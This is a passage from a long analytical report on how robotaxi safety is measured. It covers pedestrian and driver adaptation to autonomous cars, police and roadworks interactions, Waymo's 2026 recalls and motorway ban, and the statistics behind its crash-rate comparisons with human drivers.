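The argument is strongest for collisions and weaker for the two problems described here. On East Oltorf Street, the advice determined whether the car obeyed the law. In San Francisco, the harm came from waiting for advice, because a car that stops safely for its passenger can still block a fire engine. Remote staff can also improve the outcome in ways that a score for the software alone would not reflect. After a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, an agent called the emergency services and later gave the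 car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

Companies could test their claim without putting anyone at risk. For every question a car has sent to a remote agent, engineers could simulate what the car would have done with no answer, and count how often the answer changed the outcome for better or worse. They could also test the software on a closed track by giving it wrong answers, some about paths and some about facts such as whether a bus's lights are on, and report how many it rejected. If it rejected nearly all the bad paths but few of the false facts, the companies would know that an agent's mistake can do harm mainly when it is about a fact.

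Regulators would need a few more numbers, including the agents' error rate for each type of question and the slowest response times during a surge. The question rate, which all seven companies withheld, would help with planning for emergencies. It would be a poor way to rank the companies, because cars programmed to be cautious ask more often than cars programmed to take more risks, and a company could lower its rate by having its cars guess instead of ask.

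## Whether people on the street change how well the car performs

Remote agents work for the company, which can train them and count their mistakes. But robotaxis also depend on pedestrians, other drivers and police officers, whom the company neither hires nor trains. Developers who test the software as a driver assume that these people's behavior is fixed and can be sampled from past traffic. Critics reply that people respond to what the car does, so a sample taken before the car arrived doesn't show how they behave around it.

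Each side could be right about different people. A child running after a ball doesn't look to see who is driving, but a commuter who passes the same robotaxis every morning can learn how they behave. The disagreement matters for testing only if enough people respond strongly enough to change how often the car crashes or gets stuck.

### The crosswalk game

In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) used game theory to argue that pedestrians will change how they behave around autonomous vehicles. He compared a crosswalk without traffic lights to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The pedestrian and the driver both want to go first. Pedestrians usually give way even where they have priority, because they have far more to lose and the driver might be drunk or distracted.

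An example with invented numbers shows how a more reliable car changes this. A pedestrian gains 1 by crossing now instead of waiting, and loses 1,000 if the car hits her. If p is the chance that the car yields, stepping out is worth:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1,000

This is positive only if p is above 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. She therefore waits for a human driver who yields 99% of the time but crosses in front of a robot that yields 99.99% of the time.

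| | Human driver | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of yielding | 99% | 99.99% |
| Value to her of stepping out | −9.01 | +0.90 |
| What she does | Waits | Crosses |
| Collisions per 10,000 meetings on the street | 0 | 1 |
| Collisions per 10,000 track tests in which a dummy always steps out | 100 | 1 |

On the test track, the self-driving car is a hundred times safer than the human driver. On the street, it has the only collision, because pedestrians step in front of it but not in front of the human driver. The pedestrians still consider themselves better off, since each avoids a wait at a risk she accepts. A city that looked only at the track score and the collision count would miss this benefit.

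Millard-Ball's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), a summary of his argument, describes a future Manhattan where people cross wherever they like, cyclists ride in the middle of the lane, and the cars crawl. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes him as writing that for a passenger it would be "like driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children". He did not think this had to be bad. A city could put up fences to keep traffic moving or give the streets to people on foot. A planner who wants people to walk would count the slow cars as a success, even though they would be a failure for a company that sells quick trips.

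The argument holds only if the car has room to brake, so it doesn't apply on fast roads or where something blocks the view. Pedestrians must also be able to tell which cars drive themselves, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* points out. That is easy with a Waymo, which has sensors on its roof, but would be harder if carmakers hid the sensors.

It also assumes that the cars always yield, which is already doubtful. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) describes a test in which Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler stepped into a marked crosswalk in San Francisco and recorded more than a dozen Waymos driving past him. Waymo replied that its cars look for "signals of pedestrian intent", such as forward motion, according to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?* Fowler had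 taken one step and stopped, so he may have looked like he was not about to cross.

A year later, a Waymo manager said that the company had been making its cars "confidently assertive" because passive cars disrupt traffic in a city as busy as San Francisco. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) also quotes a pedestrian who was startled when a Waymo accelerated as soon as he had passed in front of it. In the earlier example, the pedestrian would wait even if the robot yielded 99.8% of the time. A company can therefore discourage people from exploiting its cars by making the cars yield slightly less often, or appear to.

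### The game with a real vehicle

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, built this idea into a small one-seat vehicle. Their model splits an encounter into short turns, and on each turn the pedestrian and the vehicle each choose to go slow or fast. If neither slows down in time, both receive a penalty, measured as the number of seconds of delay that would be equally bad. In the solution, each side becomes more likely to yield as they get closer but is never certain to, so each always has some reason to give way.

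Twenty-seven volunteers made 20 crossings each in front of the vehicle. For safety, it moved at 0.2 metres a second, under half a mile an hour, and the volunteers had to take tiny steps to match. A person on board could stop it at any time. In 572 recorded moments when the two were on course to collide, the pedestrian eventually went first 57% of the time. People yielded more as they got closer, much as the model predicts, but the best-fitting penalty was only three seconds.

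Nobody would accept being hit by a real car to save three seconds, so Soni and Fox suggest that the volunteers trusted the person on board to prevent a collision, or that the penalty mostly reflects the discomfort of a near miss. The experiment had no human-driven vehicle for comparison, so it can't show whether people treat autonomous ones differently. Its best evidence for Millard-Ball's argument was unintended. The person on board made three emergency stops, and each time the volunteer admitted to testing whether the vehicle would stop and said they would have been less aggressive without someone on board to stop it.

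### Cars that misread people

Millard-Ball's pedestrians exploit a car's readiness to stop for them. Self-driving cars also stop when nobody wants them to, a problem that Barry Brown, a professor at Stockholm University, has studied with Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen. They analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos made by enthusiasts riding in the cars, examining individual encounters in detail instead of counting events.

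The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes a family of four standing at the kerb of a residential street with no crossing. A self-driving car slowed as it approached, and the two adults waved it on. Instead, it stopped beside them for 11 seconds. When the family gave up waiting and started to cross, the car moved off, and they jumped back onto the pavement. Someone in the back seat rolled down the window and shouted an apology.

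The danger arose because the car and the family reacted to each other. The family would not have walked out if the car had accepted their offer, and the car's start was dangerous only because they had walked out. A recorded pedestrian can't give up waiting and walk, so a test that used one would miss this danger.

Brown (2024), in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, gives more ordinary examples, including cars that halted because another driver was slow to enter a four-way stop or someone had left a traffic cone slightly out of place. Human drivers resolve these situations with a gesture, the horn or a glance. Brown and his colleagues suggest that a driverless car could communicate through its movement, making and accepting offers with gaps, speed, position, indicators and stops. For instance, a car that stops well short of a pedestrian offers to let her cross more clearly than one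 that stops at her feet.

These videos show how an encounter can go wrong even when the car has detected everyone in it. They can't show how often such misunderstandings happen, because people choose which videos to upload. The footage is also from 2023 or earlier, so newer software may handle some of these scenes better.

### How pedestrians behave near driverless cars

To test whether people behave differently around a car with no driver, researchers can hide the driver. In *Ghost driver*, Rothenbucher, Li and colleagues dressed a driver as a car seat and sent the car past 67 people at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. In *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors*, Li, Currano and colleagues used the same method with 130 pedestrians in the Netherlands and found that they behaved differently. Groups looked at the apparently driverless car for longer than people on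 their own did, but looked at a normal car for less time than people on their own did. This looks more like curiosity or caution than exploitation.

In another experiment, reported in *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*, participants met cars with attentive drivers, distracted drivers and "self-driving" signs. The smallest gap in which they would start to cross did not differ significantly between the cars, and neither did their reported stress. But each participant met each situation only once, and only about half thought the car was ever driving itself. The experiment is good evidence about first meetings, but Millard-Ball's prediction is about people who have learned what the cars do.

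Results also depend on whether researchers watch people or ask them. *Wait or cross?* (2026) reviews a virtual-reality experiment in which 60 people hesitated before crossing in front of automated cars, and an Australian survey of 493 people who said they would be more willing to take risks in front of one. In *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025), a survey of 153 people, the most common answer was to wait until the car had stopped. The share who chose it fell from 41% to 30% when the imagined car had an external display to communicate with pedestrians.

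More worryingly, people in the virtual-reality experiment accepted shorter gaps in traffic on a two-way street when an automated car gave way in the near lane while an ordinary car was approaching in the far one. If this happens on real streets, a robotaxi that yields perfectly could encourage someone to walk in front of another driver, and any resulting crash would not appear on the robotaxi's own record.

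### How other drivers behave near driverless cars

Waymo's cars record the traffic around them, which gives researchers much larger samples of drivers than of pedestrians. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) used these recordings to compare how drivers cut in front of a Waymo and in front of other cars nearby.

| | In front of a Waymo | In front of a human driver |
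|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins found | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gap under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |

Drivers cutting in typically left two metres less in front of a Waymo, and a similar difference remained among cars travelling at similar speeds. This would be expected if drivers have learned that a Waymo will make room. But cut-ins under five metres were less common in front of the Waymo. The typical car cutting in was also travelling about 7 km/h faster than the Waymo, so the gap was growing and a short gap was less dangerous than it sounds.

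Alhuraish and colleagues admit they can't observe what drivers intended. Waymo's cars keep a longer distance from the vehicle ahead, which may create openings that other drivers would use whether or not a person was driving the car behind the gap. The researchers recommend that automated cars leave at least two metres of extra space when somebody might cut in. But the extra space might lead more drivers to cut in, and only a trial in traffic would show whether it does.

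A Dutch field test separated drivers' beliefs from the car's behaviour more directly, though it had only 18 participants. *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* reports that drivers accepted smaller gaps in front of a car they believed was automated, although a person was secretly driving it. They also came closer after the researchers had praised the car's behaviour. A city's drivers might therefore change how they drive after a favourable news story, even if the software stays the same.

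Several studies have also found that people follow automated cars more closely than they follow human drivers. *Beyond behavioural change*, an analysis of data from Lyft's test cars, traces part of this difference to causes other than a change in how people drive. The recordings captured the two groups in different traffic conditions, and the automated cars drove differently and varied their driving less. The difference in traffic conditions is a flaw in the comparison, but the difference in driving style is relevant to safety. A style that leads other drivers to follow more closely affects the risk of a crash, even if those drivers never notice the sensors on the roof. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* counts 48 hits from behind among 78 recent serious Waymo crashes, so the behaviour of following drivers matters.

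Human drivers sometimes respond to automated vehicles in helpful ways. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) found that people at all-way stops drove more consistently around automated cars than around each other, although the cars' caution could also surprise them. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) found that, in a driving simulator, a larger share of automated trucks cut the time people spent following too closely from 28.5% to 18.1% of their following time. Differences between individual drivers were larger than any effect of the trucks.

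People do seem to respond to automated vehicles, but the measured responses are modest and differ in direction. A proper test of Millard-Ball's prediction would require following the same pedestrians or drivers for months as robotaxis became common on their streets, and none of these studies did that.

### Police officers, fire crews and road workers

A police officer who waves a car on is giving an order, not offering to let it go first as a pedestrian would. In Leveson's terms, the officer is one of the car's controllers, so she needs feedback, which a human driver gives by nodding or starting to move. If a driverless car doesn't move, she can't tell whether it failed to detect her, misinterpreted her signal or is waiting for a remote agent.

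A driverless car usually stops when it can't handle a situation, but at an emergency scene a stopped car can block the people trying to help. Brown's examples include cars stopping in front of a fire engine. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) argues that reliable service in cities requires cars that can interact with people instead of relying on passive fallbacks like stopping. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026), SFist's summary of a CNN investigation, reports that emergency crews and city agencies were still struggling with problems that driverless cars had created, while Waymo pointed to its low rate of serious crashes. Both accounts can be accurate, because a crash rate doesn't measure delays to fire crews.

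In November 2026 Waymo announced a recall over the way its cars respond to people directing traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that a collision occurred after a Waymo had followed an officer's directions and something had then temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating its cars on 6 November, about two weeks before the announcement.

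The car recognised the officer's hand signal but had difficulty acting on it once it could no longer see her. A human driver would remember the officer and assume that she was still there behind whatever was in the way. Engineers can test this without studying a city's social life. They could have an actor direct the car on a closed track and then step out of sight, and vary when she disappears and what she does next. The recall therefore supports the developers' view that a missing scenario calls for a new test.

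Writing the full list of such tests would be harder, because officers don't all gesture alike, and one who gets no reaction will probably wave harder, walk towards the car or shout. Like Brown's family at the kerb, she responds to what the car has just done. Testing with real officers would also show how long they take to learn which signals the car responds to, which is a burden on the city.

Road workers also give instructions, mostly through cones and signs. Waymo announced a second recall that month because its cars could enter a closed motorway lane and keep driving in it. The company reported no resulting collisions or injuries but was still working on a remedy. A week earlier, California had barred Waymo's cars from motorways after several had driven into active construction zones, and the company then stopped using motorways nationwide. It had already suspended motorway service in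 the Bay Area and three other places that spring to review how its cars handled roadworks.

### The child in Santa Monica

In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) gives the NTSB's preliminary account. Five vehicles were queueing at a stop sign. The girl got out of the right rear door of the fifth and hurried across the road through the gap in front of it. The Waymo, travelling at 17 miles an hour, braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries that did not need a trip to hospital.

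Nothing suggests that she ran out because the car had no driver. Children ran out between parked cars long before robotaxis existed, and Waymo's scenario library includes pedestrians who appear from behind vehicles. On this evidence the case fits the fixed-background view, so an evaluator can meaningfully ask whether a good human driver would have done better.

The answer depends on where the comparison starts. Waymo's standard method puts its model of an attentive driver into the same conflict. The table shows how much the starting speed matters, using invented reaction times and assuming hard braking at 7 metres per second squared.

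| Driver | Speed when the child appears | Reaction time | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 17 mph | 0.25 seconds | 20 feet |
| Attentive person | 17 mph | 1 second | 38 feet |
| Attentive person who had slowed down for the school | 10 mph | 1 second | 19 feet |

If the modelled driver also starts at 17 miles an hour, the software performs much better. But a person who had seen a queue of cars outside a school, guessed that children might get out and slowed to 10 would stop in about the same distance as the software, despite taking four times as long to react. A claim about what a human driver would have done therefore has to cover the approach as well as the last second. This doesn't show that the Waymo drove worse than average, because many human drivers would not have slowed down. Anticipating the children requires some knowledge of what parents do outside schools,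 but engineers can give software that knowledge and test whether it slows down.

### Whether cars can learn local manners

Developers reply to much of this that cars can learn from data how people behave, and they can point to an early success. Slashdot's *How Autonomous Cars' Safety Features Clash With Normal Driving* reports that in a 2009 test, a Google car got stuck at a four-way stop because it waited for the other drivers to stop completely, while they kept inching forward. By 2015 engineers had programmed the car to inch forward too and watch for signs that others were letting it go, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on Slashdot (2015). A large fleet now meets more pedestrians in a week than a person does in years of driving. Its logs also record how people treat driverless cars, which crash records from before 2009 could not.

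This answers the complaint that developers sample the wrong people, but it is less convincing if people keep adjusting. In *Considering human/machine interactions*, which gives guidance on assuring the safety of automated vehicles, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf warn that a car's model of drivers can go out of date as people get used to automation, and that somebody will have to monitor the cars and the people.

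This could happen in the crosswalk example. Pedestrians learn that the cars yield 99.99% of the time and start stepping out. The company makes its cars more assertive, and people go back to waiting because they believe the cars yield only 99.8% of the time. Engineers then train the next version on a year of logs in which hardly anyone stepped out. The new version learns that people wait, which is true only while they are wary of the cars. The pneumonia model made the same kind of mistake about asthma patients.

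This cycle could end. Drivers and pedestrians in most cities have settled into habits that work tolerably well, and those habits may come to include robotaxis. A company could check by programming its cars to drive slightly differently in comparable neighbourhoods, then recording for a year how often pedestrians step out in front of them or drivers cut in. If people's behaviour settled within a few weeks, regular retraining would probably be enough.

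More data would not settle which driving habits a car should learn. Waymo told Fowler that its car might not stop for a pedestrian if the cars beside it don't yield. Many people drive this way, and stopping alone in a busy lane is also risky, since a pedestrian may walk past the stopped car into the path of one that keeps going. Fowler replied that California law requires cars to stop for anyone in a crosswalk. A car that copies local drivers will also copy the ways they break the law, and people waiting to cross have as much interest in that choice as the company does.

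## Whether crash records already include the social environment

If pedestrians exploit cautious cars and drivers follow them too closely, some of those encounters will end in crashes. Developers therefore have a strong reply to critics: they can count every crash on public streets, regardless of fault. Engineers have to choose how people behave in a simulation, but the cars in Phoenix meet real people, many of whom have lived with robotaxis for years. The count includes a collision whether the car's software misjudged a gap, a remote agent gave bad advice or the driver behind was impatient. If the total is still far below that for human drivers, developers can claim that it already reflects the effects of the social environment, even if they don't understand how those effects arise.

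This reply supports part of the human-factors view, because a crash rate from public roads measures the car, its remote staff and the public together, even when a company publishes it as a driver's record.

### Waymo's record through June 2026

Waymo compares its crashes with a human benchmark in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in those areas by the end of June 2026. It classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, including people outside the Waymo.

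| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the car being judged | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The serious-injury result is the most impressive, but it depends on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer than the benchmark predicts, a 95% reduction, which implies about 58 expected and only 3 observed. To see how much luck could be involved, assume that crashes occur independently and at a steady rate. The upper end of a 95% interval is then the expected number, μ, at which three or fewer crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

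e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2 + μ³/6) = 0.025, which gives μ ≈ 8.8

The lower end is about 0.6, the underlying figure at which three or more crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time. Three observed crashes are therefore compatible with an underlying figure from 0.6 to 8.8, against 58 for human drivers. That is a reduction of 85% to 99%, so luck can't explain the result.

Results for single cities are less certain. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, which it reports as a 100% reduction, but the benchmark predicts only about two there, so human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because its cars haven't driven far enough for the result to be statistically significant. By the RAND formula, even 271 million miles without a death would be slightly too few.

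### Adjusting the human benchmark

A raw comparison would be unfair to Waymo, which has to report much smaller bumps than people do. Excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of its reported collisions changed every vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile an hour. Human drivers don't tell the police about 60% of crashes that only damage property or 32% of those that injure someone. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags, and corrects the human injury rate for unreported crashes. Without that correction, the human benchmark would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for serious injuries or airbags, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

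Waymo also adjusts for where its cars drive. Suppose drivers in a city have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If residents do 20% of their driving downtown, the citywide rate is 2.8. An evaluator should compare a robotaxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown with a rate of 4.8, the rate human drivers would have on the same mix of streets.

The percentage reductions in crashes that Waymo reports depend strongly on the human benchmark. Waymo's injury-crash rate is similar in San Francisco and Los Angeles, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles. But the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, so Waymo reports reductions of 90% and 65%, respectively.

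Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or the vehicles involved. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi company's mileage usually covers only one of the vehicles in a collision, so Waymo compares its crash rate with the number of human-driven vehicles in crashes per mile, not the number of crashes per mile.

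The benchmark doesn't account for the time of day, because the available human mileage figures are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if Waymo's cars do more of their driving then, the comparison makes them look less safe than they are. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers, people using their phones and old cars without modern safety equipment. Including them is appropriate for asking whether Waymo improves on the driving a city has now, but not for asking whether it drives as well as a careful person could. Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive attentively.

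Modern equipment seems to account for little of the difference between Waymo and human drivers. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over about 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

### A count by outside researchers

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation. They read companies' reports of crashes involving Level 4 cars between July 2021 and December 2024, rather than estimating how many crashes people fail to report. For each crash, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side.

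They judged that 159 of 736 crashes would or might have met this standard. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, a 68% lower rate (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement about which crashes to include. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes of any severity, and counting all of them would give a rate of 7.4 per million miles, higher than the human rate. Teoh and colleagues checked their judgement against signs of police involvement in the federal data, which they found for 68% of the crashes they had called reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the rest. They also included all the doubtful crashes in the cars' total.

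Waymo has a lower injury crash rate than human drivers under either benchmark, but the size of its advantage is less certain. The IIHS study puts the human rate at 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, less than half of Waymo's benchmark of 3.77. The study's rate is lower partly because it doesn't add unreported crashes and averages over whole urban areas, including Oakland and other places around San Francisco where Waymo's cars weren't driving. Compared with 1.49, Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still a 55% reduction. This understates Waymo's advantage, because the 0.67 includes minor complaints that the study would have left out. When the study applied its own standard to both sides, the reduction was 81%.

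The study's method and judgements are independent, but Waymo supplied the mileage and the companies wrote the crash reports. The paper is still a preprint, and Teoh and Kidd have previously worked with Waymo researchers to write guidance for such comparisons. Its results for individual cities range from 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix to slightly more in Austin, where Waymo had two crashes in about half a million miles. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, concludes that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

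### Which crashes the cars avoid

The reduction varies a great deal by type of crash. The table gives Waymo's figures for some of the main types of injury crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected at human rates | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
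| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The cars do best in situations they can control. A car that obeys the signals and watches for people who don't can avoid most collisions at intersections, but when it is stopped at a red light, it can do little about a driver approaching from behind.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found much the same pattern by comparing the mix of crash types in federal data. This method can include companies that don't publish their mileage because it doesn't require it. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. The share of single-vehicle crashes was also much smaller. A language model sorted the reports, and Jang's checks suggest that its mistakes don't explain the single-vehicle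 result. The result for turning crashes is less certain because the federal data have no field that could confirm the model's answers.

Comparing the share of crashes that are of a given type can't show which drivers crash more often. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes and only about a sixth of those expected from human drivers, but Waymo has half as many of them per mile as human drivers would be expected to have.

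Jang also counted which vehicle hit the other in the more serious rear-end crashes. For every 100 in which the driverless car was hit, there were about 12 in which it hit another vehicle (95% confidence interval 5 to 23). For human drivers the numbers are equal, since an ordinary rear-end crash has one vehicle that hits and one that is hit.

At human rates, cars would hit another vehicle in about half of the 169 expected front-to-rear involvements, or 85, and be hit in the other half. If Jang's ratio applies to Waymo's 88 involvements, Waymos hit another vehicle in roughly 10 and were hit in roughly 78. On this estimate, nearly all of Waymo's 48% reduction comes from how its cars follow and brake, while other drivers run into them about as often as they run into anyone else.

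The estimate is rough because Jang's ratio comes from earlier years and includes other companies, and because it depends on the correction for unreported crashes. Without that correction, the benchmark would predict only about 57 cars getting hit, and a Waymo would look more likely to be hit from behind than a car with a human driver. Teoh and colleagues instead found that Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40% less often, but with only 13 such crashes, the true figure could be from 65% less to 3% more. The evidence therefore makes a large increase in rear-end collisions unlikely but doesn't exclude a modest one. If people follow driverless cars more closely, this hasn't caused enough injuries to cancel the cars' advantage.

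Jang also found that the driverless car was stationary in 65% of the crashes in which vehicles travelling the same way scraped each other, compared with 6% for human-driven cars. The driverless car may be blameless in most of these crashes, or it may stop where other drivers don't expect it to. A crash rate counts them the same way in either case, although an engineer would respond to each differently.

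Some of driverless cars' injury advantage comes from cars with nobody inside. Of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS comparison, 31 were empty. In Jang's data, someone was hurt in 66% of crashes of human-driven cars and 28% of crashes of driverless cars, but the figure for driverless cars with a passenger was 44%. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap in severity. Waymo replies that airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and that its airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as its injury crashes. This is a good reply, and an empty car does expose fewer people to injury, though it also adds traffic without transporting anyone.

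### Crashes that the cars might cause among other people

If a driver swerves around a stopped Waymo and hits a cyclist, Waymo leaves the crash out of its comparison with human drivers because nothing touched its car. This is reasonable because police records also leave out untouched vehicles, and adding such crashes for Waymo alone would bias the comparison. Federal rules have required companies to report some of these crashes, but there is no human benchmark to compare them with. If driverless cars caused more of them than human drivers do, the published rates would not show it.

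Crashes per mile are also a poor guide to a fleet's total effect if one car's presence changes the risk to everyone else. Statisticians call the assumption that there is no such effect "no interference". The assumption is safe in most drug trials, because one patient's pill doesn't treat another patient. It fails for vaccines, which also protect the neighbours of people who receive them. Robotaxis could similarly protect other people by slowing the traffic behind them, or endanger them by making other drivers impatient.

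At present, any such effect is probably too small to cancel the safety benefit of robotaxis. By Waymo's figures, replacing a million human-driven miles with robotaxi miles prevents about 3.1 injury crashes. To cancel that benefit, the cars would have to cause 3.1 injury crashes per million miles among road users they never touch, more than four times the number they are in themselves. The research on gaps and following distances doesn't suggest an effect that large. An effect a tenth that size would probably go unnoticed, but 90% of the benefit would remain.

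The calculation assumes that each robotaxi mile replaces a human one. If robotaxis also add traffic, their effect on crashes depends on how many human miles they replace. At Waymo's injury rates, crashes fall as long as the cars drive fewer than about 5.6 miles for each human mile they replace, provided the extra traffic doesn't change anyone else's risk. The invented fleet in the bus example drove 2.5 miles for each one it replaced. Waymo argues that its service would have to increase total driving by more than 80% before it caused a net increase in crashes, but this is not true in general, because robotaxi miles that replaced no human driving would add crashes however few they were. Teoh and colleagues are right to warn that added traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit, but reversing it would take a lot of added traffic for each human mile replaced.

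Residents may also notice the number of crashes more than the rate. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), the number of crashes involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company added cars, while its crash rate per million miles fell. Neither figure shows whether the city had more crashes in total than it would have had without Waymos.

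Interference could become more important as fleets grow, because drivers will have more reason to adapt to the cars and the cars will encounter each other more often. In the spring of 2023, Cruise's cars sideswiped each other twice, with little damage. Cars that run the same software can also fail in the same way on the same day. The interval of 0.6 to 8.8 assumes that crashes happen independently, so it is too narrow if one fault could cause several crashes at once.

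A good past record is also weaker evidence about new software or a new city. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, treats each software release as a change in the insured risk. The model uses 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles in four cities, but when it estimates a city's crash rate, it gives that city's own record only 12% to 46% of the weight and relies on the wider pattern for the rest.

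### The closed motorway lanes

Both Waymo's comparison and the IIHS study cover only surface streets. The IIHS study ends before Waymo began motorway service in 2025, and Waymo says it has not yet driven enough motorway miles for a comparison. The results therefore could not have shown how the cars would handle motorway roadworks.

The Washington Times (2026) reports that Waymo's cars in the Phoenix area drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven drove between the cones closing a lane in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, a passenger said his car sped up among construction signs and lights while police chased it, and he told his fiancée that they were going to die. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars.

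According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars could enter a construction zone and drive through it at speed because the software failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The school-bus fault was similar, in that a rule meant to keep the cars from obstructing buses led them to drive past the buses.

The problem came back in the autumn. Waymo's next motorway recall, 26E086, covers 11 entries into closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November 2026. Early in November, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. On 6 November, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on a motorway in San Francisco, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

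California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from motorways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard". CBS News reports that the latest incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had tried to correct the problem. The ban will last until Waymo shows the department that it has taken effective corrective action, but the company may still test on motorways with specialists behind the wheel.

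The 11 entries caused no collisions, as The Straits Times reported, but that is much weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If each entry has the same independent chance, p, of ending in a collision, the largest value of p that fits 11 entries without one, at 95% confidence, comes from:

(1 − p)^11 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 24%

The record is therefore compatible with nearly a one in four chance of a collision each time a car enters a closed lane. The true chance could be higher, because several cars entered one closure together and so the 11 entries aren't independent trials. Someone who looked only at crashes would have found nothing wrong on these motorways until a Waymo hit a worker or a vehicle.

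The entries don't show that Waymo drives worse than people on motorways. Human drivers also enter closed lanes and sometimes hit workers. Comparing the two would require knowing Waymo's motorway mileage and how often people make the same mistake.

The case also does little to weaken the view that engineers can test the car as a driver. An examiner would fail a learner who drove between the cones, whether or not anybody was standing behind them, and engineers can stage a closed lane on a test track. But the case does count against the claim that a low crash rate is enough. The regulator instead acted on reports of dangerous driving, and could withdraw permission before anyone was hurt. It acted within a week of the incidents it cited, whereas it had taken three weeks to suspend Cruise.

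### Measuring what the crash rate leaves out

Better federal data would be the easiest improvement. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents and then read the descriptions, some of which companies had entirely redacted. They recommend that every company report its mileage by month and place, separating driverless miles from supervised ones, and that injuries and damage be recorded in a standard way. Harkey says in IIHS's summary that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". The federal agency has since raised the damage threshold for reports, which excludes many minor collisions, but companies still don't have to publish their mileage.

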